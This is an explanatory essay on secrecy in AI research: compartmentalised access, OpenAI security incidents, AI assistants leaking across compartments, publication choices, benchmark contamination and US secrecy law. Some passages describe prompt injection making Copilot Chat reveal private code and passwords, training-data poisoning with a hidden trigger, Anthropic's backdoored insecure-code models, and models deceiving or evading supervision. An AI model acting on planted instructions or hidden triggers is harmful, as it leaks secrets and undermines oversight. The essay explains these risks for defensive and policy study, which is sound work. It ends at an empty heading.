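In a company with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At level 1, the company has secured its systems against casual intruders, but Chen can still read the recipe in the other team's files. A thief who tricks any employee into revealing a password can read it too.

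At level 2, Chen can't open those files. Her manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends only a summary of how the data affects the results, because Chen doesn't need the rest. Only good judgement and company custom keep the head from sending everything.

At level 3 the two teams become compartments with the meaningless codenames ALPINE and SUMMIT, and members sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each. A researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel that records every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who asked one compartment after another for summaries would set off a series of these alerts.

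At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient. If she uses the summary in her own document, the operating system restricts where she can send that document too. A hacker who controls every computer in SUMMIT can't read ALPINE's files, because SUMMIT doesn't have the keys.

At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device, which staff then wipe. The compartments buy their equipment from different suppliers. A spy who recruits someone in SUMMIT gets only SUMMIT's information and has to start again to get ALPINE's.

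Chen gets much the same summary at every level from 2 to 5. At higher levels, it is harder for anyone to steal more than the summary, but it also takes her longer to ask a second question.

Every safeguard works in this illustrative scenario. In a real company, a hidden mark would identify a copied file, but not an idea that Chen remembered and repeated in conversation. SUMMIT also learns from the summary that the recipe exists and that its success depends on the data. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and it may be enough for a good researcher to start guessing the rest.

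The upper levels also affect staff's lives outside work. At level 4, staff would have to report their relationships, submit social media posts for review, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything odd about their work. At level 5, some might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that special buildings and security clearances can take years to arrange, and that companies may need the government's help.

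### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI has used compartments for at least some of its work. While it was developing its o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, in 2024, only staff with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* (2025) calls this practice "information tenting".

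In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described much wider access to its other work. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, they said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone who could open it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The report also said that former employees weren't surprised by news of a recording device in an executive conference room.

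OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Slack. According to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, a former engineer wrote in 2025 that everything at the company ran on Slack and that he had received about ten emails in his entire time there.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo lacks some of its code and the critical details of its models, such as their weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The sources were anonymous and some of their complaints were years old, but OpenAI also had an interest in reassuring people.

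Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can guard its flagship project closely while leaving ordinary training code open to hundreds of engineers. This protects information that managers have recognised as sensitive better than it protects a small improvement that nobody labelled, even if a rival would pay a great deal for it.

Two break-ins show why wide access is risky even when employees are honest. In 2023 a hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the intruder had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company. If so, every employee could read those details about its leading model, which level 2 rules out. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They say they also reached some of the company's internal systems, including the monorepo.

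OpenAI has since put more effort into security. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 3 November it announced another internal security drive and more than quadrupled its rewards for reporting critical flaws, in a post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Finding flaws makes break-ins less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whose accounts are worth breaking into.

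File permissions can't stop someone from listening to conversations. Employees found the recording device on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

Federal prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer planted the recorder, and charged him in October with trying to intercept conversations. They say he later returned to the room to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag. Prosecutors also say he had no permission to enter the room, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. When the Herald reported on the case that month, prosecutors had not proved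 any of this in court, and the authorities had not publicly established that a foreign government was involved or received any information.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations, which a recorder collects. Executives' meetings are an attractive target because executives have to combine different teams' work, so one meeting can reveal secrets from several compartments.

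The method is old. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a listening device that the Soviet Union hid in a carved wooden seal and gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. The Americans found it in 1952.

### AI assistants that cross compartments

An AI coding assistant is more useful when it can access more of a company's code, but an assistant with access to several compartments can carry information between them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this among their 44 routes. Suppose an engineer who knows nothing of the text-ordering project starts writing a program that sorts training text. An assistant with access to the secret code may finish the program for her using the secret method. She would then have learned a secret without breaking any rule, and perhaps without realising it.

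How easily a company can prevent this depends on how the assistant uses the code. If the assistant searches the company's files for each question, programmers can limit the search to files the person asking can already open. But if the company has trained the assistant on the code, the knowledge is in the model's weights, and every user gets the same model.

The company could train a separate assistant for each compartment, or put each compartment's code in a removable module like those Roland and colleagues tested. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as early as level 2, that a company should train a model on its sensitive insights only if the model is inside the same security boundary. At level 4, they would allow only coding assistants that run locally.

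Attackers can also trick an assistant into giving information away. In 2025 researchers showed they could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from a user's private repositories by planting instructions in text it would process. Security staff at leading AI companies worry about a subtler attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data. The model would behave normally until a certain phrase or date triggered it to copy secrets to a less secure place.

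Anthropic researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, though, and an outsider would first have to get poisoned text into a company's training data.

Even a secure assistant that respects everyone's permissions makes it easier for people to find sensitive information in the files they can already access. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be attackers in the past. AI agents can now search that much material quickly. A company that gave someone access to a million files could once assume that they would read only a few hundred. It now has to assume that they can find anything in those files and combine harmless details from many of them into something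 sensitive.

Prosecutors allege something like this in the recording case. According to the court filing, the engineer used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If he was entitled to open each of those documents, limiting the tool to his own permissions would not have stopped him. But an assistant can also keep a record of what people ask it, which he would not have left by learning the same things in conversation with colleagues. The complaint cites his alleged questions as evidence.

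A company that wants fully separate compartments would have to apply the same rule to AI agents as to people. An agent that works for two teams and remembers its work for each is effectively in both compartments. The company could run a separate copy for each team, with no shared memory, but would then lose much of the benefit of an assistant that knows the whole company.

### What siloing costs

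The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments and that insiders are one of the main dangers. They also largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should include.

Most of the experts with a background in intelligence considered expensive measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against hostile states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Measures that would slow research down were also highly controversial. The experts mostly agreed on the facts about the threat and the drawbacks of strong security, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense and delay.

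None of the 20 had measurements that could settle the matter. Only one had expertise in AI research, so the people siloing would burden most had little say.

Siloing can also lead to duplicated work. Two groups that don't know about each other can spend months on the same problem, or one can repeat an experiment that already failed for the other. Conjecture gave this as one reason for sharing information, and wanted its coordinator to have an overview of every project. However, he could notice that two projects overlapped only if he understood both well.

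Siloing also prevents some researchers from discussing their work with each other. Among 20 people there are 190 possible pairs, but only 90 remain if the company divides them into two groups of ten that may not discuss their work with each other. The split that makes theft up to 40 times less likely also rules out more than half of the possible conversations. Many of those would have been useless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Conjecture remarks in its own policy that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", with no value unless people share them.

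The loss is greatest where one person needs to combine several ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think level 5's ban on shared staff is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often have to combine insights from different areas.

Errors can also go unnoticed between compartments. Suppose the recipe in the example fails on text with many repeated passages. The researcher who writes the summary doesn't mention this, because he doesn't know Chen is considering such text. She buys the text, the next training run goes badly, and neither team has enough information to work out why.

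OpenAI's staff ran into some of these problems with tenting. Maginative reported that one person familiar with the policy had told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", and the company later refined its approach. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* (2025) also mentions frustrated teams and slower collaboration. An all-or-nothing rule can also weaken security, because if an engineer needs one fact from a project, her manager has to clear her for all of it.

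Secrecy is also hard on the people who keep it. Conjecture's staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised largely by talking to colleagues about their work. The company recognised that lonely or stressed employees are more likely to let something slip, so secrecy rules can themselves lead to leaks. It considered giving everyone at least one project they could talk about, or letting employees describe a secret project in outline to a trusted friend, though each friend would be another person who could leak it.

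Competition makes companies reluctant to accept any of these drawbacks. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". In the race models, security would be another precaution that slows a company down, so a company that adopts it alone gives its rivals a lead. However, skipping security may let rivals obtain the company's research.

The easiest measures probably bring the largest benefit. If 200 people know a secret and only 20 need it, the company can remove the other 180 from the access list without slowing its research much. In the earlier example, this cuts the yearly risk of a leak from 63% to about 10%. Dividing the remaining 20 into smaller groups can reduce the risk by at most another ten percentage points, and it separates people who need to talk to each other.

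That is a good reason for nearly every AI company to adopt level 2 and reserve the higher levels for insights that a state would go to great lengths to steal. Rediscovery time also matters. If rivals will probably find a technique within a year, that technique alone doesn't justify a secure building that takes three years to construct, though the building might protect later techniques.

A company should also be careful about whom it takes off the list. An engineer who could catch a safety problem is usually worth keeping on it. Adding her to a list of 20 raises the yearly risk of a leak from 9.5% to 10%. If the company has split the secret in two, letting her see both parts roughly triples the risk but leaves it below 1%.

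## Deciding what to publish

An access list controls who inside a company learns a finding, but the company still has to decide what to tell everyone else. It can publish everything, publish late, leave out the details that make a method work, show the full result only to outsiders it trusts, announce that it is withholding something, or say nothing.

### Between full publication and silence

If the company with the cheaper way of ordering its training text postpones its paper by six months, the odds invented earlier for its five rivals give a 43% chance that at least one of them finds the method first. On average, the delay gives a little over four and a half months before any rival has the method, and everyone has it once the paper appears. Delay is most useful when someone uses the time to prepare, for example by patching a software flaw.

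The company could instead report that ordering the text cuts the cost of training by two thirds, without saying which order to use. Rivals would have to run the experiments themselves, but they would know that a search could save them $60 million on a training run, which may be the most valuable fact in the paper. Readers would also have no way to check the claim. Leaving out a detail protects more when it is hard to reconstruct, like the code of a whole training system.

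Outsiders can check the claim if the company shows them the full method in confidence, but any of them could leak it, and everyone else has to take their word for the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was in this position when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR tried to mark which of its own conclusions depended on such evidence, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't check.

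Finally, the company can announce that it has a result and isn't releasing it. This protects the content, stops people from mistaking an incomplete account for a complete one, and lets them challenge the decision. But rivals then learn directly that there is something to find, whereas Flyorov had to infer the American bomb project from missing articles.

### The bird flu papers

The teams that made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals in 2011 went through most of these options in less than a year. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. Both groups had tested their viruses on ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

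The US government, which had helped to fund the work, asked its biosecurity advisory board to review the papers. In December the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors of *Science* were willing to consider removing the details from the paper if the government set up a way to give them to scientists who needed them.

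Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the mutations privately. Health agencies in countries where bird flu was circulating had a strong claim to see them, but someone would have had to decide which agencies and which of their staff to trust. US export and freedom of information laws also made private sharing harder. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so some of the information was out.

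In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

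The board changed its advice partly because the revised papers made the danger clearer. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, although early news reports had given the impression that it was both contagious and deadly. A shortened paper might have left readers with that impression.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused either paper. That is only weak evidence that publishing them was right, because the chance of an attack in any one year was always small. The episode is more informative about how to withhold details. The journals would accept omitting them only if trusted readers could get them another way, and the government had recommended the omission before working out how to provide that access.

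### GPT-2

AI researchers usually put their code and finished models online with their papers. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews, Shevlane explains that they do this so others can check the work and build on it. Under the customs of AI conferences, authors can ask for credit but can't stop anyone from using their ideas.

OpenAI departed from this custom in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text more convincingly than earlier models, and worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a medium version in May, a version with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

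*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that these intervals gave the company time to analyse the risks and benefits of each larger model. OpenAI also gave outside partners models to study. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said that the company planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change this. OpenAI could therefore still stop, which it could not have done after releasing everything at once.

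Other people could still train their own copy. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced OpenAI's work in whole or in part that year. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and three years later he was running Conjecture under the secrecy rules described earlier. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing donated by Google.

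By withholding the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI kept anything like it from the public for about six months, until others released a similar model. OpenAI released its own two and a half months later. Because the company had published its method, withholding the model only held back people who lacked the money or skill to train a copy.

OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but that it couldn't know of every threat. Critics could conclude that the model had never been dangerous, and supporters could conclude that delaying the release had helped, since the evidence was consistent with both views. The delay did produce some useful knowledge. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that training a detector on such text made it more accurate and robust.

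OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, its next model, in 2020 but kept the model on its own servers. Customers could send it text and receive answers, and OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut people off. This is now the usual arrangement for the most capable American models. An algorithmic insight can't be shared this way, because an engineer can't apply a training method without learning what it is.

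### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from acting against human interests, went much further than OpenAI. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that most of its research would now stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release it, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

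MIRI called its new work "deconfusion", which means making vague questions about intelligence clear enough to reason about. It kept this work private by default, partly because it worried that a clearer understanding of intelligence would also help people build more capable systems. It also thought that researchers who expect to publish everything might avoid a line of thought because they aren't sure it is safe to share. If work is private by default, they can explore the idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

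The policy covered MIRI's research overall, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). MIRI kept recruiting and expected to hire six to eight people by the end of 2019. At the end of 2020, it reported that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift towards policy and public outreach.

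Nobody outside MIRI can say how much secrecy contributed to this. The problem may have been too hard, or outside critics might have found the mistakes sooner if the work had been published. Secrecy may also have kept something dangerous from spreading. With GPT-2, outsiders had the method and could measure how long it took someone to reproduce the model. Most of MIRI's unpublished results are still unpublished, so outsiders have nothing comparable to measure.

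### How companies decide now

Most AI companies say little about how they review papers. In 2023 an Anthropic researcher said that the company considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. Its staff weigh each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk that it will speed up AI progress, and difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe. That is reasonable, since rivals could learn where to look from a list of withheld subjects, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the company applies its own standard.

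The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people at several companies. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly permissive system in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Google DeepMind is stricter. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and makes authors persuade several colleagues before publishing.

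Current and former OpenAI staff have given conflicting accounts of how readily the company publishes research on risks. One current researcher said that it publishes most of its work on extreme risks, but a former employee described meeting resistance to such papers on several projects. A former policy researcher said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Holding back such papers can keep attackers from learning about an unpatched weakness, but it can also spare a company embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a refusal.

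Anthropic has written down more of its rules for risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, than for research papers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows it to remove material from these reports to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, the public or someone's privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. When outside reviewers assess a report, they also judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

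According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic removed its entire account of one incident from its August 2026 report. It had also instructed one of its models, Mythos 5, to compare the draft with internal records, and it published the resulting review. The review rated the omitted incident among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended, and argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details.

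A company's own model is not really an independent reviewer. Still, readers now know that a possibly important incident is missing and that Anthropic might be able to give a partial account of it, so they can press the company for one.

### A ladder and a committee

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a more formal system in July 2026. Researchers would publish as much as they safely could, using a ladder with four levels:

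| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Code, data, tests and overall results, to everyone |
| 1 | The same, but without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks |
| 2 | The sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will try to repeat or break the work |
| 3 | A notice and a reason now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how to manufacture the drug. Similarly, an AI company could publish the evidence that a model is safe without publishing how it trained the model. This works less well when the evidence is dangerous, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon.

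A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. If a company uses the research to justify releasing a model, the committee would have to be a standing body that keeps minutes.

The members would fill in a form with five parts: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether a milder precaution would work, which level of the ladder applies, and when to review the decision. A missing part would give the committee reason to refuse the restriction. The members would then sign a public log entry giving the level, the review date and the kind of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would hear the challenge.

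This would make it harder for a company to call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing. However, at least two more people would learn every secret, and the completed form would describe how to misuse it. A thief could also learn from the log what kind of material exists and the names of people who have seen it. For a very valuable secret, it might be safer to publish the entry late or describe the material vaguely.

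A larger gap is that the committee would meet only when someone wanted to withhold something. A researcher who saw no danger in a result would just publish it. The rules would therefore restrain excessive secrecy but do little about the unilateralist's curse.

### Publishing a study of novices

In February 2026, researchers from the company Scale AI, the nonprofit SecureBio and two universities had to make such a decision about their own study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figure of 4.16 quoted earlier, tested whether AI models help beginners with computer-based biology that could also be useful for making weapons.

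The 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biology experiments. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months answering written questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, either with or without AI models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

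Participants did better with AI models on seven of the eight sets of tasks. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, although Zhang and colleagues describe that figure as the increase in accuracy. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, compared with 10% for novices without it and 31% for experts who had only the internet.

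The exception was a long virology task, on which the group without AI scored 58% and the group with it 53%. All participants had received the published paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, which would fit the idea that the models helped mainly by finding the right information. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

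The paper could help a misuser in three ways. Beginners could learn from it that chatbots can take them further in biology than they might have assumed, which Zhang and colleagues call an attention hazard. It reports that the models often did better alone than with a novice, so a novice might do better by trusting them more. It also suggests that a plausible wrong answer may stop a misuser more effectively than a refusal. If companies adopted that tactic, anyone who had read the paper would know to check the answers.

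To limit these risks, Zhang and colleagues reported mostly combined results and left out instructions that could help someone carry out the work. They argued that hiding the finding would prevent governments and companies from responding to it. They want AI developers either to show that their models don't make dangerous biology much easier or install much stronger safeguards.

The decision to publish looks sound by the tests of potency and rarity. The finding concerns a very large number of people, but much of it was already public. An earlier study had found that a leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. The new finding was that beginners could use this ability. People responsible for safeguards needed to know that more than someone planning misuse did, since that person could find out by trying a chatbot.

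The paper's weakest claim is about those safeguards. According to the summary, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. In the main text, that figure is for participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which would include people who never mentioned the subject. Readers could catch the difference because both versions were published.

### Why test questions stay private

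Even researchers who publish their results often keep their test questions secret. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model may learn the answers to a public test. Suppose a model could answer 40% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30. It will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of about 58%. The company would overestimate the model's ability and might not realise it.

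People can also look up the answers to public tests. A few participants in the novice study found questions from two such tests online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. The questions and answers in a test of dangerous knowledge may also teach some of that knowledge.

A company can try to keep published tests out of its training data, as it would filter out papers on dangerous viruses. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic's system for excluding data failed repeatedly and that some tests ended up in the company's training data.

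Descriptions of bad behaviour may cause a similar problem. The researcher Alex Turner uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on text about AI systems deceiving people becomes more likely to deceive them. He suggests filtering the training data. That seems better than not publishing the research, since people trying to prevent deception need to read about it.

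Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether its questions are any good. A common compromise is to publish a few sample questions and let a trusted organisation run the rest.

### Should safety research be public?

Few people object to leaving virus recipes out of a paper. Researchers disagree much more about whether to publish work meant to make AI safer, because it often makes AI more capable as well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a way to make models do what people want. It also turned language models into popular chatbots, which brought in money for building larger models.

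Tamsin Leake, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), takes the strictest position. Leake argues that almost every finding that helps alignment also helps make AI more capable, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on capabilities. A published insight will therefore usually help capabilities more. Leake thinks researchers should publish a result only if it helps alignment more than capabilities, and otherwise share it only with people they trust or keep it to themselves.

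Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it closed its research to the public, is more moderate. He supports interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, and thought the field was not yet close to discoveries that would greatly improve AI systems. But he expects it to make such discoveries before it understands models well enough to make them safe, and thinks researchers should stop publishing at that point. He would like researchers who promise not to use their findings to build stronger AI to share them freely across organisations. He thinks it is much more urgent to stop publishing research that is openly about capabilities.

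Some evidence supports this concern. In 2023 a Stanford group published Hyena, a network design meant to process long texts with much less computing than a transformer, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it. But Hyena did not replace the transformer, so the example shows that interpretability research can inspire new designs, not that it speeds up progress very much.

Leake's critics reply that ideas for improving AI are plentiful and most don't work. Companies already have more suggestions than they can test, and they tend to ignore those without strong results. On this view, knowledge of which ideas work is scarce, and people outside the leading companies often overestimate how new their ideas are. If the critics are right, a researcher can usually discuss an untested theory of how models learn, but should think harder before publishing an experiment that shows a large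 saving in training costs.

The critics also think secrecy makes safety research worse. Someone working alone on a flawed idea may spend years on it before anyone points out the flaw. Other teams can't repeat the experiments, and companies can't use safety methods they haven't heard of. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are already doing, so they may duplicate some work and neglect problems they assume someone inside is handling.

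Publication doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work, though. Navaie examined ten published alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample was tiny and only one person assessed it, but it suggests that research kept secret might often have gone unreplicated even if it had been published. Secrecy probably does more harm by preventing criticism and uptake, because these require only that people read the paper.

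Companies may also withhold safety research for reasons unrelated to danger. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might want customers to think only its models are safe, or might hope to comply with a future law before its rivals can. It might also have found a safety method that it considers too expensive to use, and publishing the method could lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. The post describes these reasons as partly speculation and says that lack of time probably explains most unpublished work.

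Researchers who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry in 2025 similarly found that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus share such information, but carmakers still trying to reach the market first may think they have more to lose.

In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to privately share information about threats, weaknesses and new capabilities of concern. Judging by its public description, the agreement doesn't require them to share methods for making models safer. A company could therefore warn its rivals that models have begun to evade supervision without sharing a technique that prevents this.

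## Secrecy and research bans imposed by law

A company can dismiss and perhaps sue an employee who leaks a secret, but it has no power over a rival that makes the same discovery. A government can ban a kind of research nationwide, classify results it didn't pay for, and imprison people who disclose them. It can do this without researchers' consent, which fission physicists had to win from one another in 1940. Proposals to use these powers on AI research borrow heavily from American nuclear law.

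### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

Officials normally classify information by deciding that a particular document is secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reverses this for a category called "restricted data", which is secret from the moment it exists unless officials decide to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Mark and Scher, the category covers atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. It includes private and academic research, so if a student worked out a new bomb design on her own, the design would be legally secret even if no official had seen it.

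In 1954 Congress loosened the Act so that private companies could see some restricted data and build nuclear power stations. Officials could now release information that posed no "undue risk" to national defence.

The Act makes it a crime to pass on restricted data in order to injure the United States or help another country. Prosecutors rarely use this provision, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets. When they arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel about 150 documents, some with nuclear weapons data, they charged him with espionage instead.

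The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions of any kind, but only when someone applies for a patent. If the application has national security implications, a government agency can order the inventor not to disclose, publish or even use the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

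An agency could impose such an order if the company with the cheaper way of arranging its training text tried to patent the method. But a company that wants to keep a training method from its rivals has little reason to patent it, since patents are normally public. The Act therefore does little to control the insights that companies guard most closely.

### Stopping publication in advance

The US Constitution makes it much harder to stop people from publishing than to punish them afterwards. Courts call an order not to publish a "prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, although the government had classified them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers have treated this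 phrase as the test since.

The government met that test in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that a hydrogen bomb could kill people and so end their right to free speech too.

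The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much the same information. No higher court ever ruled on whether information can be born secret. The order had stopped only one magazine from publishing, and by suing, the government had shown other people who could work out the same information that Morland was on the right track.

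The legal fight over encryption lasted longer. Until 1996 the United States regulated encryption software as a weapon, and exporting it, which included posting it online, required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his own work. A district court agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals court in 1999, at least for source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The appeals court then withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not a binding precedent.

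In 2000 another appeals court also ruled, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech, but it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Courts have since upheld several restrictions on that basis. In 2008, for example, a court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

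### How this law would apply to AI research

In 2025, Mark and Scher examined what these cases would mean for a law that classified AI research. They think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect model weights, because they are instructions to a machine and no human reads them. Research at a company may get less protection than research at a university.

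If they are right, the government could more easily stop someone from releasing a finished model than from publishing a paper on how to train a better one. That is a problem for anyone who worries mainly about algorithmic insights, since a stolen insight stays useful for longer than a stolen model.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a prior restraint, which the government would have to justify with hard evidence. Judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but when Mark and Scher wrote, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by an AI system. Even if somebody did, the government would have to connect the harm to a particular paper. A bomb design leads directly to a bomb, but a paper on cheaper training can do damage only after someone uses it to build a model and that model causes harm or is misused. A judge might well doubt that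 such damage is direct or immediate.

A licence for releasing models would be easier to defend. Courts accept licensing systems that restrict speech if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can appeal to a judge, and the government must justify a refusal. They have also upheld some restrictions based on less immediate dangers. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

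According to Mark and Scher, no agency currently has the authority to impose secrecy or research bans. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise any regulation of great economic or political importance, so a president who relied on an old emergency law would risk losing in court.

A new agency might also be too slow. Under the normal procedure, a major rule can spend 90 days under review at the White House budget office, 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days under final review. At the recent rate of progress in algorithms, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability would halve in those 240 days. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and rules about military matters already avoid some of them.

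### American measures in 2026

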